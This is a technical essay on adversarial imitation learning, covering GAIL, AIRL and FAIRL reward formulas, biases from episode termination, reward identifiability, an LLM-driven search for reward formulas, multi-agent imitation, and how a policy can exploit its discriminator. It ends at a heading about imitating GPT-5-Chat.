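*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* divides the learning signal into two stages. The first, density-ratio estimation, uses the demonstrations to estimate the ratio of how often the demonstrator visits a state-action pair to how often the learner does. For an ideal discriminator with output D, this ratio is D/(1 − D). The second stage, reward assignment, converts the ratio into a reward using a formula the designers choose, called the *reward assignment function*.

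The table shows four such formulas applied to the same three ratios. FAIRL is another method related to GAIL, and r in its formula is the ratio.

| Formula | Learner visits the pair 4 times as often (D = 0.2) | Both visit it equally often (D = 0.5) | Demonstrator visits it 4 times as often (D = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D), GAIL | 0.22 | 0.69 | 1.61 |
| log D, a common variant | −1.61 | −0.69 | −0.22 |
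| log D − log(1 − D), AIRL | −1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |
| −r log r, FAIRL | 0.35 | 0 | −5.55 |

The first three formulas all rise with D but differ in sign. FAIRL's formula gives the learner a positive reward for doing something somewhat more often than the demonstrator, and a large negative reward where the demonstrator does it far more often. The argument for this seemingly perverse reward is that the learner spreads out until it covers everything the demonstrator does, then narrows toward the demonstrator's behavior.

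Each formula corresponds to a different divergence. GAIL's comes from the Jensen-Shannon divergence. AIRL and FAIRL use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two distributions. AIRL averages over the learner's behaviour and FAIRL over the demonstrator's. All three divergences are zero when the learner matches the demonstrator exactly. If it can't, the divergences can rank imperfect policies differently, and the choice of formula then determines which errors are worth correcting first.

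### A learner that goes in circles

The sign of the reward matters even when the discriminator is ideal. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed why with a three-state task. The learner starts in state 1 and can move to state 2. From there it can go to the goal, which ends the run, or back to state 1. The demonstrator goes from 1 to 2 to the goal. Suppose the current policy loops once, going 1, 2, 1, 2, goal.

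| Move | Share of demonstrator's moves | Share of learner's moves | D | −ln(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 2 to goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.667 | 1.099 |
| 2 back to 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the two routes earn

direct: 0.693 + 0.99 × 1.099 = 1.78

with loop: 0.693 + 0.99 × 0 + 0.99² × 0.693 + 0.99³ × 1.099 = 2.44

The discriminator has correctly identified the step back as something the demonstrator never does, and it earns nothing. But the loop lets the learner collect the reward for moving from 1 to 2 a second time, and reinforcement learning will favour the longer route. (Kostrikov and colleagues give the two positive rewards as 0.3 and 0.477, which are base-10 logarithms. Natural logarithms multiply every reward by about 2.3 and leave the ranking alone.)

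Further training does not fix this. If the policy switched to the direct route, D would be 1/2 for both of the demonstrator's moves, and each would earn 0.693, making the route worth 1.38. The loop would be worth 2.05 as long as the step back still earned nothing, so even a learner that already imitates perfectly would have an incentive to switch to the loop.

Ho and Ermon's derivation, in which training ends at the demonstrator's policy, does not cover this case because it assumes runs that never end. There, every policy's occupancy measure adds up to the same total, 1/(1 − γ), or 100 at a discount factor of 0.99, so more visits to one state-action pair mean fewer to another. In a task with a goal, most programs stop adding reward when the run ends. This is equivalent to giving zero reward for all the time afterwards, so the policy can raise its total just by staying longer.

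Since −log(1 − D) is never negative, it acts as a bonus for surviving. The variant log D is never positive, so the policy gains by finishing early, after which the reward is zero. Early in training, when D might be 0.1 for everything a car does, each step has a reward of −2.3, and a drive of 100 steps totals about −146 after discounting. If a collision ends the run, driving straight into the box totals only −4.6, even at a D of 0.01. AIRL's formula can take either sign, but Kostrikov and colleagues point out that it is mostly negative at first, because the discriminator easily recognises an untrained policy. It therefore also favours finishing early.

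### Rewards that work without demonstrations

A bias of this kind can help as well as harm. Kostrikov and colleagues trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose runs end when it falls over, after replacing the trained discriminator with one that returned 0.5 for every state and action. The robot therefore got a constant reward of 0.693 per step. Without any demonstrations, it scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the demonstrator's score, and beat behavioural cloning, which did have demonstrations.

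The comparison with cloning makes the constant reward look somewhat better than it should. Kostrikov and colleagues kept only every twentieth step of the recordings to make the task harder, as Ho and Ermon had done, and they note that cloning is competitive with GAIL when it gets the full recordings. Still, the agent's score, a third of the demonstrator's, can't have come from imitation. It came from the designers' choice of a positive reward formula for a task that rewards staying upright.

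Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, ran the same kind of test in small grid worlds where the learner has a task to complete. The demonstrations came from a trained program. In Empty, the learner walks to a goal square, and in DoorKey it first needs a key. The other three tasks can also end in failure. In GoToDoor, opening any of the four doors ends the run, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the learner must open the red door before the blue one, but the run ends whenever the blue door opens. In DistShift, the learner fails if it enters lava. The table gives the share of successful runs, and "repair" is a method of Kostrikov and colleagues explained below.

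| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Constant 0.693, no demonstrations | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| log D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Constant −0.693, no demonstrations | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Repair | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

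With GAIL's usual reward formula and a thousand demonstrations, the learner failed almost completely because it wandered until time ran out. With a constant penalty and no demonstrations, it solved the Empty task every time. It also succeeded in 38 per cent of runs on GoToDoor, which Jena and colleagues explain by suggesting that it simply went to the nearest door. That strategy would be expected to succeed in a quarter of runs, somewhat below the observed rate. Each figure is based on only 60 runs from three trained policies.

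Implementations of the same method can be biased in opposite directions, so a user who downloads "GAIL" also gets the implementer's decision about whether to favour staying in an episode or leaving it. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) turned the example of Kostrikov and colleagues into a pair of diagnostic tasks. In both, the learner can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or leave early. Each step earns +1 in one task, where staying is right, and −1 in the other, where leaving is right. Of three implementations of GAIL, two matched the demonstrator when staying was right and did worse than random when leaving was right. The third had the opposite bias.

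### Repairing the end of the run

Kostrikov and colleagues proposed to stop assigning zero value to the end of a run. Their program adds an *absorbing state*, which the learner enters when a run ends and never leaves, and adds the same state to the demonstrations. The discriminator compares visits to this state like any others, and the return from the last step of a run is that step's reward plus the discounted sum of the absorbing state's rewards. If the demonstrator tends to reach the end sooner than the learner, reaching the end becomes attractive.

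In the three-state task, suppose again that the learner matches the demonstrator and D is 1/2 for both moves and for the absorbing state. The direct route now earns a reward of 0.693 at every step forever, for a discounted total of 69.3. The loop earns the same except for one step with zero reward, so its total is 68.6 and the learner no longer has an incentive to delay.

The repair also worked with people as demonstrators. Wearing virtual-reality headsets, they guided a simulated robot arm to reach one of three blocks as fast as possible, or to push one block next to another. With 600 of these recordings, GAIL's usual formula failed completely without the repair and learned quickly with it. (The full method, Discriminator-Actor-Critic, also reuses old experience, which cuts the practice needed by a factor of about ten. The discriminator then compares the demonstrator with every earlier version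 of the policy as well as the current one.)

On GoToDoor, however, Jena and colleagues' version of the repair reached only 26 per cent. Every door leads to the same absorbing state. With a reward of 0.693 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, that state is worth about 69, while a run of ten steps is worth less than 7, so the discriminator's output for the door the learner opened has little effect on the total reward. Jena and colleagues recommend AIRL's formula, log D − log(1 − D), which did best or tied for best on all five of their tasks. They call it neutral because a learner that moves in a loop receives penalties as well as rewards.

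*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) compared eight reward formulas and found that this one fails elsewhere. The demonstrators were trained programs, and each formula was given the same five demonstrations per task. A score of 1 means performance equal to the demonstrator's.

| Task | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1.101 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
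| BipedalWalker | 0.966 | 0.020 | 0.324 |
| Hopper | 1.007 | −0.004 | −0.004 |
| Walker2d | 1.069 | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.101 | 1.104 | 1.105 |
| Reacher | 0.913 | 0.887 | 0.912 |

In the last two tasks, HalfCheetah and Reacher, every run lasts the same number of steps, and the formula made almost no difference. All eight formulas scored between 1.085 and 1.107 on HalfCheetah and between 0.887 and 0.924 on Reacher. In the other four tasks, a fall ends the run, and only formulas that are always positive did well. The reward e^D never drops below 1, yet it failed on Ant and reached only 0.562 on Hopper. Wang suspects that it rewards bad behaviour too much early in training. The learning algorithm also matters, since the neutral formula worked well on BipedalWalker when a different algorithm replaced the standard one.

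These results make fixed-length runs look like the cleanest solution. The documentation for imitation, a widely used software library, warns against training GAIL or AIRL on variable-length runs. Designers choose by hand when a run ends, usually at success or failure, so the ending contains information about the hidden reward. In common test tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, a learner needs only the sign of the reward to do well. The documentation adds that the absorbing-state repair does not remove this information and only lets all algorithms exploit it equally. By default the library does not allow GAIL to train on variable-length runs, but users can override this.

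*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* reports that fixing the episode length made performance much worse on its video games, and its experiments on those games kept the natural endings.

### The discount factor

In the three-state task, whether the loop has a higher return than the direct route depends on γ as well as on the formula. At γ = 0.5, the direct route returns 1.24 and the loop 1.00. Jena and colleagues worked out a general threshold for a discriminator that gives some reward R for the demonstrator's action and zero for any other. A learner that stops one step short of the goal and alternates forever between a demonstrated action and an unrewarded one gives up R now, but gets R on the next step and every second step after that. This returns at least as much as finishing if γ/(1 − γ²) is at least 1, which holds from γ = 0.618 upwards. At γ = 0.99, looping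 returns about 50 times as much as finishing.

A lower discount factor removes the loop, but the learner then gives little weight to later consequences. At 0.5, a reward ten steps away is worth about a thousandth of its full value. This loses much of GAIL's advantage over behavioral cloning.

The recordings do not contain the demonstrator's discount factor, γ, and most methods assume one. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that with few demonstrations, a value lower than the true one often gives a policy closer to the demonstrator's. Their bound on the performance gap has two terms. The first comes from estimating the reward from limited data. It contains 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 at γ = 0.9 and 10,000 at γ = 0.99, and it also grows with the number of policies that could be optimal under some reward, which rises with γ. The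 second is the error from planning over too short a horizon, which shrinks to zero as γ approaches the true value. The best γ is an intermediate value that depends on the number of demonstrations. The theorem concerns classical inverse reinforcement learning with a deterministic demonstrator, so it cannot be used to choose γ for GAIL, but the same tradeoff between short-sightedness and overfitting probably exists there.

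### Adding a reward for the task

Some designers write part of the reward by hand. For a walking robot, *Unlocking the Potential of Soft Actor-Critic for Imitation Learning* (2025) adds a weighted discriminator reward, bounded between 0 and 1, to a task reward. The task reward favours moving forward at a commanded speed and penalises sideways drift, rotation of the body and joints that exceed their limits. If the demonstrations show a calm walk but the designers command a higher speed and raise the weight of the task reward, the policy with the highest total reward may no longer walk calmly. Such mixtures are common in motion control. The designers choose the weights because the demonstrations don't determine how to trade resemblance for speed.

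### A formula found by a program

If each reward formula suits some tasks and fails on others, a program could search for a better one. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* did this with GPT-4.1-mini, a language model from OpenAI. The search began with the four formulas in the table above, written as short pieces of code. In each generation, the program picked random pairs of formulas and prompted the language model with the pairs and their scores to write better ones. It then trained a policy with every candidate, measured how close the policy's runs came to the demonstrator's, and kept the best formulas to generate the next set. The search covered 200 candidates in three hours, all on one game, a miniature Space Invaders, where the demonstrator was again a trained program.

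The winner was

reward = 0.5 · sigmoid(x) · (tanh(x) + 1)

where x is the logarithm of the density ratio. Since sigmoid(x) is D, the formula simplifies to D³ / (D² + (1 − D)²), which always lies between 0 and 1. It gives 0.25 for a pair that both visit equally often. If the learner visits the pair four times as often as the demonstrator, the reward falls to 0.012, a twentieth of that, whereas GAIL's formula still pays a third of its corresponding reward. The paper attributes the improvement to this sharper drop, which leaves near-random behaviour almost unpaid. In line with that explanation, two simpler S-shaped formulas with a gentler drop did worse.

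On the game used for the search, the new formula achieved a 20 per cent smaller distance to the demonstrator's runs and a 12.5 per cent higher score than GAIL did, the best of the four starting formulas. It also beat all four on two other games. On five simulated robots, its mean score was the highest, but its median was slightly below AIRL's. Its performance also depends on how the designers restrain the discriminator. Averaged over the three games, it beat GAIL under three of the five settings described earlier and lost under the other two. With spectral normalisation, it won by 0.80 to 0.32.

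The formula does not remove the bias towards staying. In the three-state task, a learner that already matches the demonstrator would earn 0.50 by the direct route and 0.74 with the loop. The tests could not reveal this weakness, because the robots' runs had a fixed length and none of the games rewards finishing early. In Space Invaders, where survival helps, a search would tend to favor a positive reward. The discovered formula also does not correspond to any known divergence, so the usual theory of what the learner converges to does not apply.

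The program wrote a formula that no person had derived, and the researchers worked out afterwards why it might be good. But the researchers chose the starting formulas, wrote the instructions to the language model, and allowed each candidate only one input, the discriminator's output. They also chose to judge the candidates by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the least total distance one would have to move the points of one collection to turn it into the other. This requires a rule for distances between states, such as how many metres of position count as much as one degree of steering. A discriminator was supposed to make such a rule unnecessary, but the researchers still needed one to judge the formulas.

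The demonstrations also played some part, because the distance was measured to recorded games. Anyone who used this formula to imitate drivers would therefore be applying a reward tuned on Space Invaders games played by a program, without any data from human drivers. Automating the search makes it less likely that anyone intended a given property of the formula, but the people who set up the search still choose the standard of success.

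### Which choices can better methods remove?

People who build these systems might call much of this a list of bugs, with good reason. The survival bonus arose because programs departed from the theory by treating the end of a run as worth nothing. Adding an absorbing state or using fixed-length runs removes it. With fixed-length runs, Wang's eight formulas led to nearly the same scores, so the choice among them may have little effect on the score in that setting. Designers can also leave out the task reward.

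Designers must make other choices however good the method becomes. They must choose the discriminator's inputs, which the recordings cannot determine because someone already decided what to record. With finite data, they must also limit the discriminator's form. If the learner does not match the demonstrations perfectly, they need a rule for which errors matter more. That rule can be a divergence, a reward formula or the measure used to search for a reward formula. They must also decide when a run begins and ends and how much later steps count. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu can learn the discount factor from demonstrations, but only by testing candidate values against a measure of fit that they chose.

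In the example of the car and the box, the designers decide whether the box is among the discriminator's inputs, whether a collision ends the run, and whether the reward has to account for what happens to the car a minute later. A better algorithm would carry out those decisions more faithfully, and the drivers' recordings would be the same whatever the designers decided.

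## How much of the objective do the demonstrations fix?

How much the demonstrations influence the objective depends on how far the recorded states and actions determine what earns reward. It also depends on the demonstrator, which can be a person, a trained program or another model.

### What a finite record leaves open

Suppose we describe a moment of driving with six quantities, such as position, speed and steering angle, and round each to one of ten levels. This gives a million possible state-action pairs. Four trajectories of 50 pairs each, as in some of Ho and Ermon's tests, cover at most 200 of them, or 0.02 per cent. Everywhere else, the reward depends on how the discriminator network generalises. If the drivers turned the wheel by 10 degrees and by 20, a smooth network will probably give 15 degrees a high score too, while a network that has memorised the recordings will not.

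More data would narrow this gap. With unlimited data and ideal training, the learner matches the demonstrator's policy in every state the demonstrator visits. Even then, the data do not determine the reward behind that policy.

### Many rewards for one behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000) described this ambiguity in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite later work to support the claim that it persists even with infinite data. Researchers call this partial identifiability, meaning that the data narrow the reward to a class of functions but not to a single function.

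Designers can easily exclude the reward of zero everywhere, but *reward shaping* is harder to deal with. It changes a reward r into

r + γ · Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where Φ is any function that gives each state a number. Over a run, the program adds Φ when the learner enters a state and subtracts it when the learner leaves, so everything cancels except the value of the starting state. Every policy's total shifts by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a proof from 1999 that no other additions to a reward are safe in this way unless one knows how the environment responds to actions.

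Suppose a road forks into two lanes. The left lane leads to a destination worth 10 points, and roadworks close the right lane. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be the reward still to come, which is 9 at the fork, 10 in the left lane and 0 in the right.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| At the fork, steer left | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 |
| At the fork, steer right | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 9 = −9 |
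| In the left lane, drive on | 10 | 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = 0 |

Going left scores 9 points higher than going right under both rewards, so recordings of drivers going left fit both equally well. If the roadworks then move to the left lane, the best policy under the original reward is to steer right. But if the program has stored the shaped reward as a fixed number for each state and action, steering right still scores 9 points lower than steering left, and the learner drives into the roadworks.

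This ambiguity doesn't harm a learner that only has to copy the demonstrator in the same environment. It matters when the environment changes, or when someone wants to infer the demonstrator's preferences from the learned reward.

All of this assumes that the demonstrator is good at getting what it wants. Without that assumption, the ambiguity is much worse. A driver who swings wide of a box may want to miss it and drive well, but she may also want to hit it and always choose the worst way to do it, or want nothing and act out of habit. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that choosing the simplest explanation does not separate preferences from irrationality. For example, if a programmer flips the sign of the reward and also makes the program minimise reward instead of maximising it, the behaviour stays the same and the code is barely longer. Choosing between the explanations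 requires a further assumption, such as one about the kinds of mistakes people make.

### Recovering a reward that transfers

Fu and colleagues designed AIRL to recover a reward that still works when the environment changes. Its discriminator is e^f / (e^f + π(a|s)). At the ideal end of training, the discriminator is 1/2 everywhere and the policy matches the demonstrator's, so f equals the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probability. For the demonstrator who picks A 80 per cent of the time, f is −0.22 for A and −1.61 for B. AIRL's f therefore retains the preference for A that GAIL's discriminator loses.

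But this f is the demonstrator's policy in another form. It rewards an action for being what the demonstrator would have done on the old road, so it fails at the fork just as the shaped reward does. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into the terms in g and h described earlier, and let g, the reward estimate, depend on the state alone. Since g does not receive the action, it cannot reward steering left, and h can absorb the shaping. They proved that g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h the expected future reward plus a constant. The designers can then keep g and train a new policy on it in the new environment.

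The proof needs strong assumptions:

- The true reward depends only on the state, which rules out a driver who dislikes braking hard for its own sake.
- The environment is deterministic.
- The demonstrator is optimal in the maximum-entropy sense, and training reaches its ideal end.
- The environment satisfies a *decomposability condition*. Two states count as linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and chains of such links must connect all the states.

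A robot that has to step alternately onto black and white tiles breaks the last condition, because no tile leads to both colours. Adding a point for every black tile and subtracting one for every white tile changes every policy's total equally while the robot keeps walking, so no one could detect the change from recordings. Letting the robot stand still for a step restores the condition.

Fu and colleagues again used trained programs as demonstrators. They first built small random worlds with 16 states, in which the state-only g recovered the true reward. When they changed how actions led from state to state, a policy trained on g did as well as one trained on the true reward, while a policy trained on a reward that also depended on actions did little better than random behaviour. In a maze whose wall moved between training and test, only the state-only version of the method reached the goal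 consistently. In the hardest test, they disabled and shrank two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. A new policy trained on g learned to turn round and crawl, and scored 130. A policy trained on the true reward scored 316, while the policy copied by GAIL scored −59 and did not move forwards.

The restriction to states can lower performance. On HalfCheetah, in a test without transfer, the state-only version scored 892 and the unrestricted version scored 1,840, perhaps because the hand-written reward for that task depends on more than the state.

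Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) report in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that several groups that later implemented AIRL got poor transfer in some settings, and that critics blamed the decomposability condition or gaps in the proof. They propose a different condition, rank(P − I) = number of states − 1, where P is the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the best policy, and I is the identity matrix. This means that there are no two separate regions that the policy could enter and never leave. They prove that a large random P almost always meets the condition, and conclude that AIRL's design is sound and that the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm causes the failures. Algorithms that reuse old experience make the updates noisier, so Zhang and colleagues recommend learning the reward without such reuse and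 allowing it only when training the new policy. They report better transfer with this combination.

The practical advice may be right, but the tile-walking robot is a counterexample to the theory. The robot satisfies the rank condition if it can eventually reach every tile, yet the extra points for black tiles are still undetectable and would mislead it on a floor where it could stand still. The random matrices are also unlike most physical environments, because they allow a jump from any state to any other in one step.

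### Fitting the data and missing the task

Zhou and Li argue that looking for the one reward that best fits the demonstrations is the wrong aim. They define a task by a set of acceptable policies and a partial ranking of policies. A reward is *task-aligned* if every acceptable policy scores higher under it than every unacceptable one. The best-fitting reward may not be task-aligned, because the demonstrations may be few or may come from an environment that behaves differently from the learner's.

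Protagonist Antagonist Guided Adversarial Reward (PAGAR) keeps every candidate reward that fits the demonstrations well enough, and trains a policy, the protagonist, to do tolerably under all of them. The protagonist's *regret* under a candidate is the best achievable total reward minus the protagonist's own total. PAGAR estimates the best achievable total with a second policy, the antagonist. It repeatedly searches for the candidate under which the protagonist's regret is largest, and trains the protagonist to reduce that regret.

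Suppose the box lay on the right in every recording, so the drivers always passed it on the left. One reward that fits the recordings gives 1 point for each pass on the left. Another gives 1 point for missing the box and subtracts 10 for hitting it. The learner then practises on ten drives, and in two of them the box is on the left.

| Policy | Total under "pass on the left" | Total under "miss the box" | Largest regret |
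|---|---|---|---|
| Always pass on the left | 10 | 8 − 20 = −12 | 22 |
| Pass on the clear side | 8 | 10 | 2 |

A method that used only the first reward would train the learner to hit the box twice. PAGAR selects the clear-side policy because it has low regret under either reward. But this result depends on the scale of the rewards. If the first reward gave 20 points per pass, the clear-side policy would have a regret of 40 and PAGAR would select the other policy.

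Zhou and Li tested PAGAR in grid mazes where the learner observes only a small area in front of it. With ten demonstrations, PAGAR needed less practice than GAIL and a related method. With one demonstration, it was compared only with the related method and again needed less practice. It also did better than the baselines when the demonstrations came from a simple maze and the learner trained in harder ones. On simulated robots, PAGAR improved an existing method that learns from stored data without further practice. Averaged over four training runs, the score rose from 81 to 93 on HalfCheetah and from 113 to 121 on Ant, and stayed at 108 on Walker2d.

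All of these tests used the environment's hand-written reward to measure success at the task. The method's guarantees also require that at least one candidate reward is task-aligned and that some policy has low regret under all the candidates. A setting determines how well a reward must fit the demonstrations to count as a candidate, and Zhou and Li suggest adjusting it according to how learning turns out. Someone therefore has to judge the outcome by a standard that the demonstrations did not supply.

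### Programs and people as demonstrators

Many of the experiments so far, including Ho and Ermon's, used trained programs as demonstrators. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) tested whether this matters. They built a single program with more than 50 adjustable choices, including four reinforcement learning algorithms and seven ways of restraining the discriminator, and used it to train more than 500,000 agents.

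The study had ten tasks. Five used simulated walking robots, with programs as demonstrators. The other five used a simulated five-fingered hand. In three of these, a program demonstrated turning a pen, opening a door or hammering a nail, and in the other two, people demonstrated the door and hammer tasks. Each task came with 11 trajectories, of which the researchers kept every twentieth step. They first trained more than 120,000 agents, setting 57 choices at random for each. They then dropped the clearly bad options and trained at least 250,000 more. An agent's score was its average on the environment's hand-written reward over all of training, so agents that learned faster scored higher. To compare two options, such as two reward formulas, the researchers used the 95th percentile of scores among agents with each option. This is roughly the best score a practitioner could expect after trying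 13 random settings of everything else.

Rescaling the inputs often mattered more than the reward formula or the learning algorithm, and could either help or hurt. Discount factors between 0.97 and 0.99 worked on every task. Starting from a cloned policy helped little, because updates from an untrained discriminator soon made the policy worse. Spectral normalisation was the best regulariser for the discriminator overall, although it did worst for GAIL on the three small video games described earlier. The absorbing state was crucial when runs could end early. Without it, −log(1 − D) did much better than the other reward formulas on tasks where longer runs go with better behaviour. Adding the absorbing state removed this advantage, as one would expect if the survival bonus had caused it.

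Several of the best choices were different when people supplied the demonstrations.

| Choice | Program as demonstrator | Person as demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Best reward formula | log D − log(1 − D) | −log(1 − D) |
| Discriminator's input | States and actions, on most tasks | States alone |
| Restraining the discriminator | Unnecessary on the easier tasks | More useful than with a program on the same tasks |
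| Size of the discriminator | Matters little unless very small | Smaller is better |
| Discriminator's learning rate | Higher | Lower |

Orsini and colleagues suggest several reasons. A person may sit still while thinking and then act, so the same state usually leads to idleness and only occasionally to the decisive movement. A person's actions may also depend on more than the current state. The discriminator also needs more regularization with human demonstrations, which suggests that it can more easily overfit to the quirks of human recordings.

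Other reasons come from how the recordings were made. The demonstrators decided when they were done, and some took more than 200 steps, while the learner's runs always lasted exactly 200. The learner had to move at a different speed from the demonstrator, which may be why the recorded actions did more harm than good. It also could not avoid some states that no demonstrator had visited. For a step with D at 0.001, the formula log D − log(1 − D) gives a reward of −6.9, while GAIL's formula gives 0.001. The first formula's penalty grows without limit as D falls toward 0. Orsini and colleagues note that the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which corresponds to GAIL's formula, is bounded, while the KL divergence, which corresponds to the other formula, is not. They suspect that the bounded divergence suits data that the learner cannot match exactly.

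They conclude that artificial demonstrations are a poor proxy for human ones, and that researchers who test only on artificial data may develop algorithms that do badly on human data. They acknowledge that it is hard to generalise from only two tasks. Some of the difference may also have little to do with people, since a program that could end its own demonstrations at any point would produce the same mismatch in length. Even so, the designers' best settings depended on who had made the demonstrations, so the two sources of the objective are not independent.

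### Imperfect demonstrators

In the door task, the hand-written reward is highest when the door is fully open, but a person might stop slightly before that. In the hammer task, some recordings score so low that Orsini and colleagues suspect the person failed. Adversarial imitation cannot distinguish these cases, so a perfect imitator would fail as often as the recorded people did.

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning already allows for occasional mistakes. Zhou and Li relax this further, requiring only that the demonstrator do well, not optimally, under a candidate reward. With either approach, we cannot tell from the recording alone whether the person left the door ajar by mistake or because it was open far enough. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies here too. Designers who filter out failed recordings have to decide what counts as a failure.

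### When the demonstrations come from a model

Demonstrations are expensive to collect, so *SD2AIL* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) generates more with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data and can therefore turn pure noise into new samples. This network is also the discriminator. Its score for a state-action pair depends on how well it can remove noise added to the pair.

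In each round, the network generates new state-action pairs, and the program adds to a pool those that score above the average for the real demonstrations. It then trains the discriminator to classify both real and pooled pairs as the demonstrator's. It draws seven generated pairs for every real one, so 87.5 per cent of these training examples are the network's own output. The program also samples pairs more often when the discriminator still gives them low scores.

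With a single real trajectory, the method scored 5,345 on Ant and 5,885 on HalfCheetah, each about 26 per cent above the demonstrator. On Hopper it scored 3,441, compared with the demonstrator's 3,402. The learned reward also correlated more strongly with the hand-written one than in an earlier diffusion method, at 0.90 instead of 0.77 on Hopper. Li, Fang and colleagues attribute the gain to clearer training signals. On a fourth task, Walker, the peak score was 4,557 with generated data alone, 4,907 with only the new way of choosing which pairs to replay, and 5,743 with both.

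The generated pairs contain no new observations of the demonstrator. They extend one trajectory according to the diffusion model's assumptions about which pairs resemble each other, and the same model is used to select which ones to keep. On Hopper, the researchers used features from a trained network to measure the distance between the generated and real pairs. It fell to 85 during training, compared with 305 for a random policy, so the generated data resembled the demonstrations without matching them. As on Ho and Ermon's Humanoid task, scores above the demonstrator's are evidence that the policy performs the task well, but not that it behaves like the demonstrator.

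The paper describes the original data as human expert demonstrations, but the Ant demonstrations probably came from a program. Their average score of 4,228 is the same as that of the program Ho and Ermon used as demonstrator. If a program did produce them, no person's behaviour entered the objective for that task.

### Exact imitation among other players

A single learner that matches its demonstrator exactly never reaches states missing from the recordings, so what it would do there does not matter. It does matter when other players can steer the learner into those states. Suppose that, at a junction, drivers on the side road always wait because those on the main road would not brake for them. The recordings then never show anyone pulling out or how a main-road driver would respond. An imitator that brakes hard for anyone who pulls out has the same occupancy measure as the recorded main-road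 drivers only until a side-road driver discovers that it gives way and starts pulling out.

Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, analysed such cases mathematically. They assume that the demonstrators play a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can do better by changing only their own policy. They use the *Nash gap* to measure how exploitable the imitators are. This is the most that any one player could gain by deviating while the others keep to their learned policies. The gap is zero if the demonstrators visit every state and the imitators match their state-action frequencies exactly. If some states are unvisited, even an exact match can leave a gap proportional to 1/(1 − γ), the effective length of the game, which is the largest possible gap up to a constant factor.

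Imitators can match how often the demonstrators visit each state and still earn far less reward, even when the demonstrators visit every state. Bergerault and colleagues construct a game with three states and two cooperating players, in which two different pairs of policies visit every state equally often. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the demonstrators' total reward is about 67 and the imitators' is −100. A discriminator that receives only states could not distinguish the two pairs. Orsini and colleagues found that, with a single learner, demonstrations without actions worked almost as well as those with actions on most tasks, but their finding may not carry over to games.

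It is also hard to check how exploitable a learner is. Bergerault and colleagues proved that computing the smallest Nash gap compatible with a given matching error is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, for which there is no known efficient general method. This holds even when the game's rules and rewards are fully known.

There is a usable guarantee when each demonstrator's policy is a *dominant strategy*, meaning that it is best whatever the others do. The Nash gap is then at most 2nε/(1 − γ)², where n is the number of players and ε is the imitation error, the average difference in action probabilities in the demonstrators' states. For two players with γ at 0.99 and ε at 0.001, the bound is 40, and the gap can never exceed 200. Driving seldom has dominant strategies, since whether it is safe to pull out depends on what the other drivers will do.

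## How does a policy exploit its discriminator?

A policy exploits its discriminator when it earns a high score through behaviour that does not resemble the demonstrator's in the respects that matter. If a discriminator relied mainly on speed, a car could score well by driving into the box at the same speed as the recorded drivers. Researchers can't detect exploitation from the score alone, because it is high whether or not the resemblance is real. They need another measure, such as the length of an answer or whether it is correct, and they have to decide that this measure matters.

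### A correct discriminator that stops learning

A policy can exploit its discriminator even when the discriminator is correct. In the two-action world, the demonstrator picks A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. If the designers freeze the discriminator when the policy picks each action half the time, the rewards stay fixed at 0.956 for A and 0.336 for B. The policy ends up picking A every time, because that earns 0.956 per step, while matching the demonstrator earns an average of only 0.83.

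The frozen discriminator gives the right probabilities for the policy it was trained against, which picked A too seldom. Its higher reward for A was a correction to that policy, and reinforcement learning turned the correction into a permanent preference. If the designers resume training the discriminator, the reward for A drops to 0.59 and the reward for B rises without limit, because now only the demonstrator ever picks B. (The policy has to try B occasionally to collect that reward.)

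### Imitating GPT-5-Chat

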